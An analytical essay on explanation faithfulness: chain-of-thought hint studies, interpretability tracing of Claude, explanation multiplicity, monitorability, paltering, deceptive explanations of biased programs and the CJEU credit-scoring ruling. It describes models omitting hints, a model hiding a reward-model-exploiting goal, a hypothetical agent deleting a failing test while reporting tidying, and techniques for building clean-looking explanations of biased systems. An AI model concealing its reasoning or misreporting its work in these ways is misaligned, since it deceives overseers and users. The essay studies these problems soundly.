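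When researchers plant a hint, they know one thing that influenced the answer, which they rarely know about ordinary decisions. But a hint in a quiz question is an unusual influence, and how often a model acknowledges one kind of influence may be weak evidence of how often it acknowledges another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logical puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

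### Is leaving out a hint a falsehood?

In a December 2025 reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava challenge the standard reading of these results, arguing that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, and a few sentences can't include everything that influenced its answer. Suppose a student hears that her professor favours answer C, looks for an argument for it, and finds a good one that persuades her. If she then gives the argument without mentioning the professor, everything she says may be true.

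They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In some hints, a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others gave the answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares. For every combination of model, hint and question set, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer.

They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. In one, they replaced all of it with three dots and took a changed answer as a sign that the reasoning had played a part. In many settings more than 20% of the failed reasoning passed this test, and the highest figure was 60%. In another, they trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. By this standard, at least half of the failed reasoning they could test in one model, Llama 3.2 3B, contained a step that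 affected the answer.

These tests show that the model used what it wrote, or the knowledge behind it, but not that what it wrote was a true account of how it reached the answer. Similarly, a man might persuade himself to buy a car by listing its virtues, having made the list only because his brother recommended the car. He used the list, but it leaves out his brother's recommendation.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number of responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses, the chance that at least one would mention the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. They take this as evidence that models often leave out the hint for lack of room. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach 89% after 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶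 ≈ 0.89), and an overseer who read one response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

For the metadata and black-square hints, sampling more responses barely raised the chance that at least one would mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this chance would have grown similarly for every hint if mentions were a matter of luck. That doesn't follow if the starting rates are very different, because a model that mentions a hint once in 1,000 responses has only a 1.6% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses.

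Their best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between versions of a question with and without the hint. Suppose a model gives answer C a 10% chance when it reads the plain question followed by the reasoning it wrote for that question. If researchers add the hint but keep the same reasoning, the chance rises to 25%, so the hint has a *direct effect* of 15 percentage points. If they instead keep the plain question but use the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint, the chance rises to 50%. The hint therefore has an *indirect effect* of 40 points through the reasoning, although the reasoning never mentions it.

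With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't merely an excuse added afterward. The results from two larger models were less uniform. With the metadata hint, the effect for Qwen 3 32B was negative, so its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava used another model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but its judgments were unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of their tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

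They are right that an omission alone doesn't prove an explanation false. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and their tests don't show how many of the omissions accompany a false account. A hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning gives a false account of where its steps came from.

### Looking inside

Examining a model's internal activity can settle some of these cases. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it produced an answer. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out which features led to which others.

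For example, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the trace, Claude appeared to activate a feature for Texas first and then produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The swap shouldn't have had that effect if Claude had memorised an answer to the whole question. The researchers also found some direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is true but incomplete.

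The same method showed that Claude had given a false account of a calculation. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily work out, by five. The user had suggested that the answer was 4. The trace showed Claude working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the intermediate step. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new one. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested.

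Simple addition is an even clearer example of the difference between a useful method and a true account. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. The trace showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

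When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school.

| | What Claude described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No carrying found |
| Size of the sum | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | Somewhere near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5, which is 95 |

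The method Claude described gives the right sum for any two numbers, so a child who learned it could predict every answer Claude gets right. But as an account of what Claude did, it is roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the rest. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head". This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their choices from general knowledge of what would be plausible.

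Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by replacing the internal signal for "6 and 9" with one for "1 and 4". Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but only 6 and 9 produce a carry. Claude's answer should therefore fall to 85 if it carried, and stay at 95 if the traced account is correct.

In a related experiment, Claude seemed to work out the date of a journal article by adding the volume number, 36, to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the signal for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports their account of the last digit but doesn't test the carrying.

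Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral, and proposed that they add by moving around it as a hand moves around a clock. On a dial with ten positions, moving forward 9 from 6 ends at 5, which gives the last digit of 6 + 9 without carrying. This may be a different process from Claude's, or a similar one described at another level.

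### The limits of tracing

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than from Claude. The researchers therefore can't rule out a carrying step that the method missed. It also takes a person a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt with only tens of words.

Checking is difficult partly because the researchers don't trace Claude directly. They train a second model with more readable parts to imitate it, so at first the explanation is true only of this surrogate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. The features belong to the surrogate, but the intervention changed Claude's own answer to "Sacramento", which might not have happened if the surrogate had misrepresented Claude. The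 intervention was therefore a partly independent check that could have refuted the explanation.

A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, has a weaker check. One model turns an internal state of the system into a few English phrases, and another turns the phrases back into an internal state. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original state. For three Claude models, the recovered states captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. But a false description can still identify the right thing. If everyone at a party wrongly thinks a certain guest is drunk, "the drunk man by the window" will lead people to him. Similarly, training would reward a false phrase as much as a true one if both led back to the right state.

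Interventions helped here too, but didn't settle every interpretation. For example, the English phrases suggested that a model believed someone was testing it. The researchers made prompts more or less realistic, and the measure of this supposed belief changed as they expected. But it would have changed in the same way if the internal state had only represented how artificial a prompt looked. To distinguish these interpretations, they would need an artificial-looking prompt that the model didn't take for a test, or a realistic one that it did.

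### Many explanations that pass

Looking inside a network can also produce too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small neural networks on simple logical tasks so that the team could list and test possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate this. The network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for "first 1, second 0" and "first 0, second 1".

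Méloux and colleagues studied a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then asked which logical step each neuron in a circuit might be performing. On average, 535.8 interpretations of each circuit fitted its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543.

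A circuit that can do a job alone may not be the one that does it in the complete network. So the researchers also tried the reverse approach, which keeps the whole network. They started with a possible algorithm and searched for neurons that could represent its steps. To test a match, they gave those neurons the values they would have had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

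The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the reverse approach. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem might be less severe in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

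They suggest several responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough, and stop asking which is true. Another is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those a partial explanation would leave out. A third is to test each explanation in several ways. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because needing one more neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

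Given their results, it is much harder to show that an explanation is the only true one than to show that a particular explanation is false. Even if a dozen other accounts of Claude's addition passed every test, the school method could still fail the test with "1 and 4".

### Testing on a system with known workings

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting with a system they understand. To test an explanation method, they could write 20 lending programs, each with a different rule, and count how often the method identifies the right one. The programs would have to separate the factors that cause a decision from those that usually accompany them. If the lender had used income as well as postcodes, a method that always gave income as the cause would have appeared to work.

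With neural networks, researchers can at least know what they trained a model to do. Anthropic mentions a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It tried to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. It was reluctant to admit this when asked, but tracing revealed features for the biases. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

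But someone who knows how a model was trained may still be wrong about the process behind its output. The researchers had also trained this model to add chocolate to recipes, and expected it to do so because of the same hidden goal. When they traced its suggestion of chocolate for a soup, most of the influence came from paths that didn't involve that goal, as if the model had also learned a simple habit of adding chocolate.

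Another approach is to build a system that uses the explanation to produce its answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a true account of how the system got from the translation to the answer, though it doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did. The method also works only for questions that someone could turn into a program.

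Jacovi and Goldberg insist that researchers test even models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Many people thought that *attention weights*, which control how much a network draws on each word, would show which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on this. Similarly, a method that finds the known rules of 20 short programs may still fail on a language model.

### Is prediction the meaning of faithfulness, or evidence of it?

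Mayne and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by defining faithfulness in terms of prediction, so their simulation tests measure it directly. They argue that hint tests and searches for reasoning errors will become less informative as models improve, because there will be fewer failures to catch. Unlike hint tests, which mostly reveal flaws in an explanation, predictive tests can show how good it is.

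Their definition is appealing because nobody has to decide what a model's "real reasoning" is or choose among 45,543 interpretations. It also allows explanations to be partly faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted because they thought no explanation would ever be perfectly faithful.

The addition case shows why faithfulness must mean more than prediction. Suppose an observer who has never learned to add reads Claude's account of carrying. If Claude makes no mistakes, she can now predict every sum, so her normalized gain is 1, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as perfectly faithful. The researchers' account would help her less, because "estimate the size and look up the last digit" doesn't tell her how to make the estimate. Neither account would help an accountant, who could already predict every sum. So the score depends on what the observer already knows, which has no bearing on whether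 Claude carried the one.

Mayne and colleagues could answer that better test cases would expose the false account. If the tests included replacing "6 and 9" with "1 and 4", an observer who believed in the carrying would predict 85, and would be wrong if the researchers' account is right. Such tests would bring prediction much closer to truth. But their own tests used only ordinary inputs, and two different processes can give the same outputs on all of those.

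Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about the quiz system applies directly only to tests of how well people do their own tasks, though it is sometimes taken to apply more widely. They treat predicting the model's outputs separately, as a test that relies on the model assumption, and leave the merits of that assumption for later discussion.

Researchers at OpenAI scored labels for parts of a network by how well each label predicted when its part would be active. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they acknowledged that the score can't distinguish a label for what the part does from a label for something correlated with it, and that the second kind of label may fail when the data change. The lender's income explanation failed in the same way after the pay rises.

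It therefore makes more sense to treat successful prediction as evidence of faithfulness, and to ask how well a false explanation would have predicted the same cases. If it would have predicted them just as well, as the school method does for ordinary sums, the success is very weak evidence about the process.

### Reasoning that only has to be useful to an overseer

Some researchers judge a model's reasoning by whether it would help an overseer notice or predict bad behaviour, a property they call *monitorability*, rather than by whether it is faithful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very informative for this purpose even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation.

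A false statement can be a reliable warning. Suppose a man complains to his wife about terrible traffic only on evenings when he has been to the betting shop. The complaint is false, but once she notices the pattern, she can tell where he has been. Similarly, a model about to cheat on a programming task might write something that an overseer could learn to recognise as a warning, whether or not it was true.

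Young reports that Meek and colleagues found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because its reasoning leaves out key factors. For example, a model that deleted a failing test might truthfully write that it was tidying the files. Zaman and Srivastava defend such incompleteness, but here it would hide the deleted test from an overseer who relied on the explanation.

The findings so far give qualified support to monitoring models' written reasoning. It often contains useful signs of what a model will do, but how much varies sharply between model families. Zaman and Srivastava note that even researchers who doubt its faithfulness tend to value it for catching unwanted behaviour, while warning against relying on it alone. Models can also hide information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to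 exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

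## What changes when the explainer gains from being believed?

The shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings had nothing to gain from being wrong, but our lender benefits if refused applicants believe its explanation. They won't complain, and nobody will ask about the postcode list.

The lender could mislead an applicant in three ways. It could say something false, such as "We refused you for low income." It could say something true that leaves a false impression, such as "Nine in ten of the people we refuse have low incomes." Researchers call this *paltering*. Or it could say something that merely has the form of a reason, such as "We refused you because you didn't meet our lending criteria."

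Only the statement about why the lender refused her is false. The one about nine in ten is true, and the debt adviser could use either statement to predict 900 of the 1,000 decisions. The one about lending criteria is true of everyone the lender refuses, but it leaves the adviser guessing at 500.

### A clean explanation of a biased program

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to build explanations that would make people trust a program they should reject. They had records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender.

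The researchers then built a program that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail and missed court dates. It was a list of if-then rules, so they could show it to some of the students. They also used an algorithm to write three imitations that closely matched the program's outputs but used different facts. Each of 41 students saw either the program or one imitation, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

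| What the students saw | Agreement with the program | Race and gender mentioned? | Jail and missed court dates mentioned? | Students who trusted the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An imitation | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An imitation | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| An imitation | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is too wide to attribute to chance. The students' reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

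The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw an imitation that left out race and gender still trusted the program. Rudin's label for surrogate models, "summaries of predictions", would be a similar warning.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when a clean explanation of this kind has to exist. Three quantities matter. Let *d* be how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the program. Let *r* be how often the best substitute program, built without the forbidden facts, disagrees with the original. Let *c* be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining the substitute in terms people find acceptable. Then there is a clean explanation that disagrees with the original program at most

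d + 2r + c

of the time. This follows because disagreements can at worst add up. The unrestricted explanation disagrees with the substitute at most d + r of the time. A clean explanation of the substitute does worse by only c, and going back from the substitute to the original program adds another r.

If d and r are both 1% and c is zero, the total is 3%. Anyone who accepts 97% agreement could then receive an explanation that hides race completely. The value of r will be small whenever race can be predicted from other facts, such as a person's address. If two facts always go together, an explanation can cite only the innocuous one and still match every output.

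### True statements that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from keeping quiet. Someone who palters says true things to create a false belief.

In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated with a buyer whom the researchers had trained. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing, but more than $60 million for commercial development. The students earned a bigger bonus for a higher price, so they had good reason to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially. All the buyers did. Some admitted it, some said they would build housing, and some paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

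| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The small differences between the palter and the lie could easily be due to chance. The sellers also trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's plans. The sellers then rated the buyers' honesty from 1 to 7, giving truthful buyers 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3.

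People who wouldn't lie may still palter, which means misleading someone with true statements. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants chose between the truth and a lie, and 55% of them lied. Others chose between the truth and a palter about how well the car had started in freezing weather, and 71% of them paltered, even though the palter gave them only a 60% chance of a bonus, compared with 80% for the lie. A law that punished only false explanations would therefore probably lead to more paltering.

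Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a palter, a true statement used to mislead, more harshly when it answers a direct question. That makes paltering worse in an explanation, since someone has usually asked why.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers, three of this paper's other four co-authors said she had no part in collecting the data for either of these experiments, and the fourth didn't know.

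### Reasons with nothing in them

In Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real one, but only when the favour was small. When the researchers asked to copy 20 pages instead of five, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all. Saying "I'm in a rush" raised this to 42%. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people pay attention to what a reason says even for small favours, and are less willing to help if the person asking could have avoided the problem. So empty reasons seem to work mainly on people who have little at stake and aren't paying much attention.

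Computer programs can give much longer empty reasons. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a route on a map showing each route's travel time. A program then recommended a route, usually a slower one, and explained why. The researchers had in mind a shop owner who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop.

The explanations drew on well-known findings about what people want from an explanation, which designers of AI systems often treat as good practice. People like to hear why one option is better than another, so one program compared its route only with even slower routes. People don't expect a complete account and rarely check one, so another program gave many true but useless remarks about topography and traffic signals. A program that recited formulas for speed and distance relied on people's dislike of statistics.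 Another chatted like a friend and praised the driver's "discerning taste".

Forty-four of the 50 people changed their route at least once. The selective comparison and the long-winded account each succeeded more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the formulas and 18% for the flattery. When the researchers replaced the explanation with a plain table that ranked the routes by speed, the bad recommendation still succeeded 10.7% of the time, so the formulas and flattery added little. The comparison with the table is imperfect, because the ranking also made it easier to see that the recommended route was slow. Nobody had to drive the routes, so people lost nothing by changing their minds.

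### Keeping the explanations people like

Masters and colleagues also asked people which program they would install in their own car. The long-winded one was chosen by 40%, and the one with the selective comparison by 38%. A carmaker that kept whichever program its customers preferred would end up with one of the two that misled them most, even if nobody at the company intended to deceive them.

Suppose our lender drafts ten explanations for its refusals, one of which is true, and keeps the one that applicants rate highest. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that such ratings reflect how convincing an explanation is, not whether it is true. If all ten are equally convincing, the true one has a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Its chance is probably lower, because the true reason is the applicant's postcode, and people tend to be angry when they hear that and rate the explanation lower.

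Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes deliberate deception (through fabrication, concealment or manipulation) from unintentional deception, which comes from the limits of explanation methods and from human biases. In a grey area between the two, people know about a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. The lender would be in that area if an analyst told the manager that the income explanation came from data without addresses, and the manager kept using it because complaints had fallen. The manager didn't invent the explanation and may partly believe it.

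Choosing the lender's explanations by how well they predict would rule out the star-sign letter. But success on familiar cases is much weaker evidence that an explanation is true when the explainer can choose what to submit. Suppose a regulator accepts any explanation that correctly predicts 90% of past decisions, and that every true explanation passes, along with one in five false ones by luck. An analyst with nothing to gain submits her first idea, which is as likely to be true as false. If it passes, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to 83% (1 ÷ 1.2).

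Now suppose that half of all lenders submit a true explanation, while the other half draft ten false ones, test them on their own records and submit one that passes. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The regulator sees the same pass as before, but the probability that the explanation is true is now only 53% (1 ÷ 1.89).

The regulator could insist on the most accurate explanation instead of accepting any that passes. This would have helped in the bail experiment, because the most accurate of the three imitations did mention race and gender. But it beat the most trusted one by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of roughly 8,000 test cases. If race had correlated perfectly with some innocuous fact, the most accurate imitation wouldn't have been ahead at all.

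Testing explanations on cases that the explainer didn't choose would help more. An investigator could change only the race in a defendant's record and run the program again. The clean explanation implies that the result will never change, so one change would refute it. Recipients can also ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students ask for explanations of the program from different angles, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the program. Six people are too few to show how well this works in general, but follow-up questions are also a good defence against paltering. The owner of the land, for example, could have asked what would be built on it.

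### The doctor's short version

Some people give misleading accounts for unselfish reasons. The doctor Besold and Uckelman describe leaves out worrying details to spare the patient. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the patient could find out that the account is simplified, and on whether the full account would change what she does.

A doctor who prescribes a drug that slows clotting can fairly call it a "blood thinner". This is a simplification, since the drug doesn't make blood thinner, but the leaflet in the box describes what it does, and a patient who read it would take the same dose and be just as careful with kitchen knives.

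Suppose a surgeon tells a violinist with severe dizziness, "This operation stops the attacks in nine people out of ten." That is true, but the operation also destroys the hearing in one ear, and the violinist might well prefer the dizziness. Adding "Ask me if you want to know more" would not excuse the surgeon, because the violinist had no reason to suspect that her hearing was at risk. If a missing detail would change the patient's decision, the surgeon has to volunteer it.

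Even if the detail wouldn't change her decision, it matters whether she could find out about it, because the surgeon may have misjudged what she cares about. He might not know that she plays the violin. She can correct his mistake only if she knows that she has heard the short version. This matters more if the surgeon earns a fee for each operation, since he will find it easy to believe that the details are irrelevant.

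The hardest case for these conditions is a patient who would refuse a life-saving operation because of a one-in-100,000 risk. A doctor who kept quiet about the risk would change her decision and probably save her life. Someone who cares most about her health will think this justifies the omission, but the doctor could instead tell her about the risk and help her see how small it is. Some patients ask in advance not to hear about such risks, which makes the omission their own choice. If she hears the truth and still refuses, she may die of a mistake the doctor could have prevented by misleading her. People who want patients to make their own decisions have to accept that this will sometimes happen.

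### The ten-euro phone contract

European law now requires explanations to be both true and usable, following a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to Heise's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*, the agency referred her to the data it had disclosed, which described her creditworthiness as very good. Anyone who relied on that data would have predicted that the operator would accept her.

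An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency still didn't explain the refusal, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. That court wasn't sure what the agency had to tell her and asked the EU's highest court.

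Under a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), a credit agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true of the process. On a natural reading, an explanation that matched 98% of the agency's decisions but named different facts would not be enough.

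The explanation also has to be useful to her. The press release suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which would let her predict the result if her data were different. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains, the court reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and they can't do that effectively unless they understand the decisions.

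According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, the Vienna court had wanted her to receive much more, including her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. It also wanted her to see other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

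To see why, suppose the agency had sent her the equation

score = 620 − 48a + 31b − 7ab

and told her that she needed 600 to pass. This might be exactly what the program calculates, but she couldn't use it without knowing what a and b stand for. With 40 factors instead of two, she would struggle even if she had all the definitions. An agency that didn't want her to understand might be happy to send it. Suppose it had instead written, "You have lived at your address for eight months. With two years, you would have passed." She could then check whether eight months was right, and challenge the decision if she had really lived there for five years.

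But she couldn't check whether this sentence was true without the formula, or someone who had it, so she would have to trust the agency. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court decided that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which will weigh the company's interests against hers and decide how much she may see. It also held that Austria can't have a rule that generally denies people access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

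The critical article *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions by AI systems. It argues that the court made it harder for people to assess these systems independently by excluding in-depth technical information and introducing a burdensome balancing procedure.

Paltering makes this objection more serious. The sentence about her address could be true even if her age had counted against her far more. The agency has to say which data it used and how, so leaving out her age would break the rules, but she couldn't discover the omission from the sentence. An official with access to the formula could, but the press release describes the official's task as deciding how much of the protected information she may see, so someone would also have to ask the official to check the explanation against the formula.
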